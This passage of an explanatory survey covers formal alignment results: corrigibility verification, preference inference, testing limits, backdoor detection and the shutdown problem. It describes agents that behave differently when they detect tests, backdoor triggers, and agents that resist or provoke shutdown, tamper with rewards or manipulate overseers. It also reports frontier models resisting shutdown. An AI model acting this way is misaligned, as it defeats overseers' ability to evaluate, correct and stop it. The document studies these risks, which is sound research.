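Another option is to check only what an agent will do over a limited period. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker may have modified in any way, whether it will ever stop being corrigible, that is, stop letting people correct it or shut it down. An imaginary device that could tell whether any given program halts would not help, because the same problem would arise for agents that could use the device.

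For any fixed period, however, Nayebi proves that a checker can certify safety in randomised polynomial time. This means the check makes random choices, has a small chance of being wrong, and takes time that grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. In a summary of this work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, he describes the undecidability results as simple reductions that others may already have known. He recommends verifying safety repeatedly over short periods.

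This is compatible with Pérez-Acle's theorem about deadlines. Simulating an agent for T steps takes time roughly proportional to T, which counts as polynomial if the period is short enough to simulate. The theorem rules out only a check that is always correct and much faster than the simulation.

Errors can add up over repeated checks, as they can over repeated self-modifications. A checker can reduce these errors by running the random part of each check more than once, which takes more time.

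A more basic problem is that an agent can be safe for a whole period and still end it in a position where harm is unavoidable in the next. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 65 metres to stop. A checker that looks one second ahead won't notice that the car is about to drive off a cliff until the edge is 30 metres away. The period has to be long enough to include both the harm and the time people need to prevent it. Engineers can calculate that length for a car from its speed and brakes, but nobody knows how far ahead a checker would have to look for an AI system that could spend months preparing an attack.

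## Proofs that the evidence cannot settle what a system values or will do

Undecidability limits what a checker can work out from code it can read in full. Other proofs concern limits on what a checker can observe. As in the button example and the example of the two reporters in the vault, two possibilities produce exactly the same observations but call for different verdicts, so no method that uses only those observations can be right about both.

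The observations don't make either possibility, A or B, more likely than it was before. By Bayes' rule,

odds after observing = odds before observing × P(observations | A) / P(observations | B),

and the last ratio is 1. Anyone who ends up confident in A must have had other grounds for it, such as an assumption made in advance or a different kind of observation.

### What a person wants

Developers often can't write down exactly what they want an AI system to do, so some researchers try to infer it from human behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that would explain what a person does. The usual methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. But people make systematic mistakes. If a chess player keeps leaving the queen undefended, a method that assumes nearly rational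 play may infer that the player wants to lose it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They explain the person's behaviour with a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skills and biases. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, which makes the problem easier than it is in reality. Watching the person for longer can't help, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

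Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What a helpful assistant should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Tea |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

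The same construction works for any policy. The rational explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, which implies that the chess player wanted to lose each queen. The anti-rational explanation reverses the rewards and assumes a planner that minimises them. The indifferent planner ignores rewards, so it fits the behaviour equally well with any reward function. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

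An assistant can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Its regret is the difference between the best reward it could have obtained and the reward it obtains. Suppose R is the reward function with the largest gap, D, between the best and worst ways of acting. If the assistant's regret under R is r, its regret under −R is D − r, because negating the reward swaps the best and worst ways of acting. At least one of these regrets is D/2 or more. So whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the greatest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

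### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They then argue as follows:

1. Take any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour. A short additional program applies p to R, which gives π.
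2. Another short program turns π into any of the three explanations in the table. For the indifferent one, it only has to wrap π in a planner that ignores its input.
3. Each of the three is therefore longer than the simplest explanation by at most c, the length of these additions.

The correct explanation can't be simpler than any of the three by more than c. It also has a mirror image, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R. Since (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, the mirror image explains the behaviour too, and it takes only a few more symbols to write down. For example, if the original explanation is that a mother loves her children and sometimes makes mistakes, the mirror image is that she wants them to suffer and is very bad at making that happen.

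These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct pair is written as the single digit 0. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express basic operations such as negation briefly. Even then, a few extra symbols can matter, because under a standard preference for simplicity each additional bit halves an explanation's weight, so ten bits change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. A sensible explanation might therefore outweigh its mirror image because it needs no minus signs.

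However, Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible explanation to be more complex than the three in the table, because it has to include the strength of each bias. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so an explanation that matches somebody's judgement contains information that the behaviour doesn't supply. These arguments are reasonable, but this part of the case is still a conjecture.

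Physicists face a similar ambiguity when they divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, but it rarely matters to them because all the divisions predict the same history. An assistant acts on the reward function alone, so it has to get the division right.

### What a few assumptions about people can do

Armstrong and Mindermann saw "no reason for despair". They hoped that minimal assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

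A small calculation shows how much one assumption can do. Suppose people choose each option with probability proportional to e^(βR), where β measures how rational they are, and someone chooses tea 80% of the time and coffee 20%. Then

e^(β(R_tea − R_coffee)) = 0.8/0.2 = 4,

so β(R_tea − R_coffee) is about 1.39. If β could be negative, the person might prefer either drink. Assuming that β is positive is enough to show that they prefer tea, and knowing its exact value also gives the strength of the preference.

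But the assumption gives the wrong answer for someone who smokes every day and sincerely wants to stop. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore examines exactly which errors in a model of human behaviour still allow correct inferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains about the reward function under several popular models, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the errors each model tolerates. It concludes that researchers will never realistically eliminate the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

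An assumption about how people choose can help an observer infer their preferences even if it treats them as irrational. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would move away from a hole wherever the larger reward was, so an observer can't infer their preferences from their path. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist learns more than they would from watching the rational person.

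Researchers can also try to learn the biases, as the title of *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. This method still assumes that people are not too far from rational. Data can expose a wrong assumption only if it mispredicts behaviour, so researchers could predict behaviour correctly and still infer the wrong preferences without knowing it.

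### Nine tests of a system with one parameter

The same pattern appears in testing AI systems. Agarwal argues that if a checker never approves a misaligned system and always finishes in a practical amount of time, it must reject some aligned systems, because it can test only finitely many inputs. In the example, a system with one parameter θ takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, meaning θ is at most 0.05.

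A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned, and one with θ = 0.06 is not. They give different outputs only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. Suppose a checker tests the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Both systems output 1 every time, so the checker, which must reject the misaligned system, also rejects the aligned one. Every system with θ below 0.1 gives the same nine outputs, so this checker has to reject every aligned system.

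These tests are badly chosen. One test at 0.05 separates the two systems, and it gives the wrong answer only if θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal gets a general bound by choosing the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the checker has chosen its tests. Any n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, either between neighbouring tests or at one end. If the boundary is in the middle of that gap, the checker must reject a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, or 0.05 for nine tests.

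But a checker normally knows the requirement before it starts testing. The bound also assumes that the checker chooses all its tests in advance. If it instead chooses each test to halve the remaining range of possible values for θ, nine tests locate θ to within 1/512.

The proof has a more basic flaw. Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that takes the system itself as input, but then argues that two systems with the same tested outputs must get the same verdict. That holds only if the checker has access to nothing but outputs. A checker that can read the parameter can simply compare it with 0.05. The proof therefore covers only black-box testing, a much smaller class of solutions than the theorem is stated for.

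Reading the parameters of a large network may not be enough, because verifying a network from its weights is NP-hard. But that is Agarwal's other argument, and it is less independent of the argument from the limited number of tests than Agarwal claims. With a fast method for NP-hard problems, a checker could verify such networks from their weights, and the limit on tests would no longer matter.

Agarwal's own experiment shows that a checker with access to a network's weights can certify infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation. The network takes two numbers, has 32 hidden units, and is supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The checker passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of individual inputs, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the output. It certified 49% of the region. It reached no verdict on 64% or more.

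Agarwal presents this failure as confirmation of the theorem. But the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may break the requirement somewhere in the region. If so, certifying the whole region would have been a mistake.

Black-box tests can also work well if people accept a small chance of error. In the example with one parameter, a checker could try 5,000 random inputs and approve the system if at least 95% of the outputs are 1. The checker would misjudge either of the two systems less than 0.2% of the time. This works because the system treats a test input like any other input.

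### Systems that can recognise a test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems that behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Its theorem assumes that evaluators see behaviour in only finitely many situations, that a system's behaviour can depend on cues that it is being tested, and that two possible systems behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of that kind can tell the two systems apart.

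The third assumption already includes the indistinguishable pair, so the theorem follows almost immediately. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional. It matters only if such pairs exist among the systems people might build. The proof would also work for systems that can't recognise tests, but the ability to recognise them explains why more tests of the same kind don't help.

A simulation illustrates this with an agent crossing a grid that contains lava and a bridge. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment, they appear only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path if it sees enough guardrails and a risky shortcut if it doesn't. Over 100,000 runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in the tests and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. A few tests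 without guardrails would have exposed the second agent, but the evaluators would have needed to know that guardrails were the cue.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how different the two kinds of behaviour can be:

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action between testing and deployment, and I is how much information the cues give about which of the two is happening. If I is 0, the system must behave the same way in both. If I is 0.005, the probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. This bound gives evaluators a reason to make tests resemble real use, but it offers little protection against rare disasters. Guaranteeing that V is at most one in a million would require reducing I to about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

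Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to try to answer the objection that training might favour simple behaviour and so avoid systems with a separate rule for tests. The model learned to output the label "refuse" after a message saying it was being evaluated, and "comply" after a message saying it was deployed. With those exact messages, it chose the intended label every time on new prompts.

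When Santos-Grueiro reworded the messages, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, including just one of the 1,440 meant to indicate deployment. It had apparently learned to respond to particular wording rather than to the idea of a test. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce behaviour that depends on a test cue when developers deliberately reward it, but not how often such behaviour arises unintentionally.

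### What a defender can learn from the inside

Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers evaluators who see only behaviour, and the paper recommends also examining a system's internal activity. Two systems that act alike in every test may still compute their actions differently.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which the same action fits two exactly opposite reward functions. Alice has a hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he will.

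If Alice were a program, someone could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below one half. But this reading assumes that variables with names like "cards" and "behaviour" mean what their names suggest, and neither brains nor trained networks have labelled variables.

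Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when access to the whole model is enough to detect hidden behaviour. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. They define a game in which every model gives each input a 0 or a 1:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from a given class.
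2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's complete description, but the attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. Without this rule, the attacker could choose an f that already treats the trigger as a special case, then make f* by moving the special case to a random input. The defender might then see a function with one special input, along with a different input, and could not tell whether it had been given f or f*.

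If computing power is unlimited, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Agarwal's one-parameter systems have a VC dimension of 1, because no such system can output 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

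The defender relearns the function from a random sample of its inputs and outputs, then predicts the output on the suspicious input. The sample must be small enough that it usually excludes every input whose output the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's actual output. If d = 10 and ε is one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender is wrong at most about 0.015% of the time. If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker may be able to change the output on one of d inputs whose outputs give the defender no information about each other.

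VC dimension also determines whether an algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, so without limits on computing power, defending a class is about as hard as learning it. With realistic limits, a defender can efficiently protect any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently, as well as some classes that no algorithm can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that these additional classes exist when programs can consult a shared random function, and conjecture that they also exist without one.

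Defence can also be much quicker than learning. One example is decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Only about one random input in 2ᵏ reaches any given answer that is k questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore generally has to use a deep answer, and random inputs rarely go that deep in a tree of moderate size. The defender can flag any input that goes unusually deep, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

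There is no such defence for every kind of model if, as most cryptographers believe, an attacker can scramble a program beyond practical analysis.

Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training and stops when it detects that training is over. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because such a system's trigger need not be randomly chosen, so the positive results may not carry over. Relearning the model from its outputs is also an unsatisfying defence if a similar learning process produced the deception.

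They are more hopeful about methods that look at how the model computes its answer, as the one for decision trees does. A defender might find the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training. But looking for unusual activity in individual parts may not work. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simpler formula on only one input. On random inputs, every part of it still receives every combination of values at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula makes the special case visible.

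### Which information gets round which proof

Even with access to internals, we need assumptions about people. A complete brain scan could show how a choice came about, but somebody would still have to decide which processes express what the person wants and which are mistakes. Conversely, knowing how people choose doesn't reveal whether an AI system is hiding something.

| Proof | What the observer has | What could settle the question | What remains uncertain |
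|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | A person's complete behaviour | Assumptions about how people choose | Whether the assumptions are true |
| Agarwal, finite tests | Some of the system's outputs | The system's parameters | Whether anyone can analyse a large network fast enough |
| Santos-Grueiro | Behaviour in recognisable tests | Tests without the cues, or internal activity | Whether evaluators can find every cue or interpret the activity |
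| Christiano and colleagues, hidden behaviour | The finished model and one input | The model's training history | Whether the history reveals enough |

Training history is promising because developers know much more about a system they trained than about one they received from an attacker. Christiano and colleagues note that the defender in their proof could easily find the trigger if it had information the attacker used to build the model. But developers can't distinguish the two reporters in the vault example from a record of the training data alone. They would also need a record of how the network changed during training, and they would need to understand what those changes meant.

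## Proofs that the requirements for an agent that accepts shutdown conflict

Even if people could read an AI system's values perfectly, they would still have to decide which values to give it. One modest aim is corrigibility, which means that the agent lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't try to influence whether they do. Researchers have broken this aim into short lists of requirements that look reasonable one at a time. Agents that meet all of them are hard to find, and under some assumptions none exist.

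Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent with a shutdown button. They didn't expect anyone to fit real agents with such buttons, but shutdown is the crudest form of correction, which makes it easy to analyse. They looked for a utility function that would give the agent five properties:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
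3. It has no incentive to press the button or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds successors and helper programs only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers had one utility function for the normal goal, possibly a flawed one, and another that rewards shutting down. The simplest design uses the first if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers are as likely to press as not. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent expects 5 on average. It can get 9 by giving up 1 to keep everyone away from the button, so it breaks requirement 2. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent expects 15 but can get 20 by making sure that somebody presses. An agent that can't reach the button might cause harm on purpose so that somebody presses it. They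 proved that when manipulative actions of these two kinds are available, the agent will prevent the press if the utility of shutdown is low enough and cause it if that utility is high enough.

A shutdown payoff of 10 removes both incentives, but only while the task is worth 10. If the agent's prospects improve, it will have an incentive to prevent shutdown, and if they get worse, it will have an incentive to get the button pressed.

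### Making the agent indifferent

To keep the two cases balanced, Soares and colleagues adapted a method of Stuart Armstrong's that adjusts the shutdown payoff for every action. Let U_N be the utility function for the normal goal and U_S the one for shutdown. If somebody presses the button after the agent takes action a, the agent gets U_S plus

f(a) = E(U_N | not pressed, a) − E(U_S | pressed, a),

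where E is the expected value. The first term compensates the agent for the work it will miss, and the second cancels whatever it expected to get from shutting down. It now expects E(U_N | not pressed, a) in both cases, so it won't pay anything to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when somebody presses, because nothing it does afterwards affects f(a).

But the agent also plans as if nobody will press the button. In one example, the normal goal gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build an arm that presses the button after tails.

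| | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Utility after heads | 10 | 10 |
| Utility after tails | 0 | 10 (compensation for shutdown) |
| Expected utility | 5 | 10 |

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the compensation is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and breaks requirement 3. It would also dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads, which breaks requirement 2. If it couldn't reach the button, it could commit itself to doing something destructive after any bad news, so that people would shut it down.

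The agent fails requirement 4 as well. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines. Software that ignores shutdown commands is worth 100 to the normal goal, and software that obeys them is worth 99. If somebody presses the button and the machines don't stop, U_S is −1,000,000. The agent still writes the software that ignores shutdown commands, because f(a) rises to 1,000,100 and the agent expects 100 whether or not somebody presses the button.

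Two of the requirements conflict here. If requirement 5 means that the agent must act exactly like an ordinary maximiser until somebody presses the button, it can't give up even one unit of utility to keep its successors stoppable. A weaker version of requirement 5 avoids the contradiction, but then somebody has to decide how much utility the agent should give up. An agent willing to give up any amount might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

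Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination of the two utility functions would work, but they didn't prove it. They thought a different kind of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem, and that the problem with successors would be harder. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, listed six requirements, five of them from the 2015 paper, then constructed an agent and proved that it would meet them in "a large set of non-hostile universes". Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes whether the agent decides to obey from whether it and all its subagents actually shut down. An indifferent agent has no reason to manipulate the instruction, but it may also have no reason to keep the shutdown machinery working.

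### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved more general results in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). His theorems apply to any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, even if the agent has no utility function.

In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These choices change only the chance of a press. The theorem says that if the agent prefers what will happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what will happen after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. There are six conditions:

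- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better prospect.
- It doesn't mind shifting probability between prospects that it considers equally good.
- It predicts what it will do or get at the next step and takes this into account now.
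- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that many agents would plausibly expect to do more good by staying on, so under these conditions they would resist shutdown.

An agent with no preference about shutdown would avoid this result, but the Second Theorem shows how rare such cases are. It keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness, which requires that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long.

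Suppose this agent has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4. By completeness, it must be indifferent between them. It prefers a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4, so by transitivity it also prefers the long run with 5 to the short run with 3. In the same way, it prefers the short run to a long run with 3 facts or fewer. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run are ties. In each of the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, the agent prefers one length, and by the First Theorem it will try to get that length if it can influence the button.

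The Third Theorem concerns what an agent will give up to control whether its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down now and running for one more step in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers discovering nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to discovering 50 facts and then shutting down. So it will give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown. In general, more patient agents will give up more to prevent or cause a button press, and an agent with no patience isn't much use.

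### Choosing which condition to drop

Any agent that is guaranteed not to manipulate the button must violate at least one condition of these theorems. Thornley therefore examined each condition, asking whether a useful agent could violate it and whether violating it would make the agent accept shutdown.

Most of the candidates have serious problems. An agent that doesn't think even one step ahead, or doesn't want better chances of getting the outcomes it prefers, is unlikely to be useful. Developers could train an agent to dislike manipulating the button, but it could do so in many ways, including threats, misleading arguments, decoy buttons and copies that ignore commands. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods it met in training, or its dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. The indifferent agent of 2015 violates the condition that preferences don't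 depend on what else is available, and it has the faults already described.

The paper found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes, but Thornley later developed a proposal that drops completeness. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone with job offers in two countries may prefer neither, and still prefer neither after one employer adds £100 to the salary. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made them prefer that job.

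Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions until shutdown. The fact-discovering agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when the trajectories are the same length, but would have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs. The Second Theorem doesn't rule out such an agent, because its preferences are incomplete.

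The agent also needs a rule for uncertain results. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes that it should ignore how likely each length is. For example:

| Action | Facts if it shuts down early | Facts if it keeps running | Chance that it keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Prevent a press | 1 | 9 | 100% |

An ordinary maximiser expects 6 facts if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it prevents a press, so it prevents a press. Thornley's agent compares early shutdowns only with other early shutdowns, and long runs only with other long runs. Preventing a press gives it one fewer fact in each case, so it leaves the button alone.

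This argument works only if manipulation makes things worse for every run length, which can fail in the coin example. Suppose the agent benefits from heads only if it is still running. If it watches the coin, long runs are worth 5 on average. If it builds the arm, only runs with heads continue, so long runs are worth 10. Short runs are worth nothing either way. An agent that compares ordinary averages for each length will therefore build the arm. A rule based on what the agent's actions cause might avoid this, as Soares and colleagues hoped for their own agent.

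### Training an agent not to care about length

Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an option when it strictly prefers another. So an agent that sometimes chooses a short trajectory and sometimes a long one in the same situation prefers neither. He and four colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). In the paper, simple agents collect coins in a small grid, where they can press a button to delay shutdown.

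In each round, the agent earns a reward for the coins it collects, relative to the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length. The reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length within a series of rounds. Suppose, as a simplification, that a repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9. Over two rounds with perfect scores, an agent gets 2 for choosing different lengths and 1.9 for choosing the same length twice. If it can't remember its first choice, it can't plan to alternate, so its best policy is to choose each length with probability 1/2, which gives 1.95 on average. It still gains by collecting as many coins as possible in whichever length it chooses.

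Thornley and his colleagues found that agents trained this way learned both to collect coins effectively and to choose randomly between short and long trajectories. But the score for collecting coins is relative to the maximum available at the chosen length. If a short trajectory allows 2 coins and a long one allows 10, an agent that chooses each half the time can score 100% while collecting an average of 6 coins instead of 10. This would matter less in practice if people usually decided how long the agent ran.

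In the experiments, training produced the right pattern of choices in a small grid. A large model trained this way might still have a preference about shutdown, because it might learn to choose randomly only in situations that look like training. Trajectory length is, however, much easier to measure than manipulation.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that unfinished tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown, according to *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper about turning records of agents' work into shutdown tests. This fits the First Theorem's prediction, but models could also resist for other reasons, such as imitating characters in their training data.

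### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi's work on how much communication is needed for alignment led him to look for a small set of values, and he chose corrigibility. He first proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements from 2015 across a certain class of environments.

In these environments, shutting down gives zero reward forever, and some catastrophic states give a positive reward. Another action, tampering, replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice any genuine reward. An agent that maximises its total reward won't shut down while it expects anything better than zero, and it will tamper if it can. For example, if the largest genuine reward is 1, the constant is 3, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, tampering is worth 30, while honest work is worth at most 10.

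The theorem is narrower than "no single reward" suggests. It applies only when the reward is positive in catastrophic states, so it does not cover a designer who penalises catastrophes. Its conditions also make tampering more attractive than any other option.

Nayebi's alternative is an agent with five objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for a person's approval, without acting alone or switching itself off.
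2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that change what other goals could achieve, compared with doing nothing.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic, which normally means that no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one. His agent actually maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart to give the same result in his setting. Suppose the weights are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Waiting has weight 8 and scores +1, against −1 for not waiting, so the agent gains 16 points by waiting. It could lose at most 8 points on truthfulness (weight 4, scored +1 or −1), 3 on impact (weight 3, with a penalty of 0 or 1) and 2 on the task (weight 1, scored from −1 to 1). These losses total 13, so the agent always waits. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and avoids impact. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, the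 best policy in a one-round game meets every requirement except the one about successors, which doesn't arise there.

The agent succeeds because its objectives directly reward waiting and honesty, every score has a limit, and the game doesn't include tampering. Having five objectives doesn't exempt it from the theorem, because their weighted sum is still a single number. If the agent could replace that sum with a larger constant, it would have the same reason to do so as the agent in the impossibility proof.

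Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, assuming that every successor inherits the five objectives. The proof requires the benefit of behaving safely now to exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds. With an impact penalty of 0 or 1, weights alone can guarantee this only if each round counts less than a third as much as the one before. A reward five rounds away then has less than half a percent of the weight of an immediate one. This is close to the impatience that Thornley expects to make agents less useful. For more patient agents, Nayebi relies on capping rewards. Capping only the task reward would not satisfy his bound once each round counts at least half as much as the one before, because the bound's allowance for later safety scores is then too large by itself.

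The proof also allows for small errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* describes the resulting chance of failure as growing linearly. The bound is linear in the size of the errors, but it also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If each round counts 0.3 times as much as the last, that factor is about 73,000 after ten rounds, so the errors must be tiny for the bound to be informative.

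Even a perfectly corrigible agent can do harm. Nayebi gives the example of a person who always approves, even when the task is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. The agent waits, tells the truth, gets approval and does the task, although shutting down would have been better. To guarantee a benefit in the one-round game, he assumes that people refuse whenever the task looks worse than shutdown, and that shutting down immediately is not harmful on average.

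### Whether the first priority crowds out the rest

A commenter on Nayebi's summary objected that an uncertain agent with strict priorities would in practice consider only its first objective, because the second matters only when two actions tie exactly on the first. If one action has a 99.9999% chance of keeping the off switch working and another has a 99.9998% chance, the agent must choose the safer action, however much better the other is for the task. Exact ties are rare under uncertainty, so the agent might never work on the task.

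Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives are one-step tests, not long-term goals. An agent gets the full score for deference by waiting, whatever happens later. Only the task requires it to look far ahead, and the task has the lowest priority. This also suggests that his bound for many rounds is too pessimistic. If an agent can get the full safety score in every later round whatever it does now, only the task reward can accumulate, and large enough weights on the safety objectives can outweigh it.

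The reply is convincing for waiting, which depends only on the agent's own choice. It is less convincing for the off switch and for impact, because the agent has to predict how the world will change. In the one-round proof, waiting never affects the switch, so the weight on the second objective doesn't need to be very large. But if some way of doing the task made the switch one percentage point less likely to work, the weights above would lower the weighted sum by only 0.05, and a slightly better result on the task would make up for it. The weighted sum avoids paralysis by allowing trades like this, which strict priority is supposed to prevent.

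The commenter agreed that the formal scheme does what it should, but said the challenge is getting a real AI system to be short-sighted about the safety objectives in the right way.

### What the two routes leave unproved

Thornley's theorems narrow the search for a workable design in much the way Dardashti recommends for physics. They list the conditions that together lead to the problem, so a designer can test what happens when each one is dropped, and Thornley chose to explore dropping completeness. Nayebi's theorem gives less guidance, because a designer could avoid its conclusion just by penalising catastrophes or preventing tampering. Most of the useful detail is in his positive proof, which states what the objectives must measure and how far apart their weights must be.

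Designers can also change the requirements. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) give up requirement 3 and propose agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped people's control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. It might also manipulate people into switching it off, a problem Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge but consider less serious than Soares and colleagues did. The two main routes, incomplete preferences and strict priorities, can also be combined, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for doing so in a model where the AI system is uncertain what people want.

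Thornley's proposal still needs evidence that training can give a capable model the right preferences, and that those preferences will persist in situations unlike the ones in training. His statement of the problem also has no separate requirement about successors. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs may have no more reason than the indifferent agent to put any resources into making its construction machines stoppable.

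Nayebi reports no experiments. He suggests ways to measure each objective in current language models, but says that the measures of truthfulness and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) and would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. He says that whether the method can scale to current models at a reasonable cost is an important empirical question. His theorem shows what an agent would do if it pursued the five objectives almost perfectly. Developers would still have to show that a trained model pursues them at all, and a model that had learned only to score well on the measurements would look the same in training as one that pursued the objectives.

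## Proofs that oversight has a minimum cost, and how debate was redesigned around them

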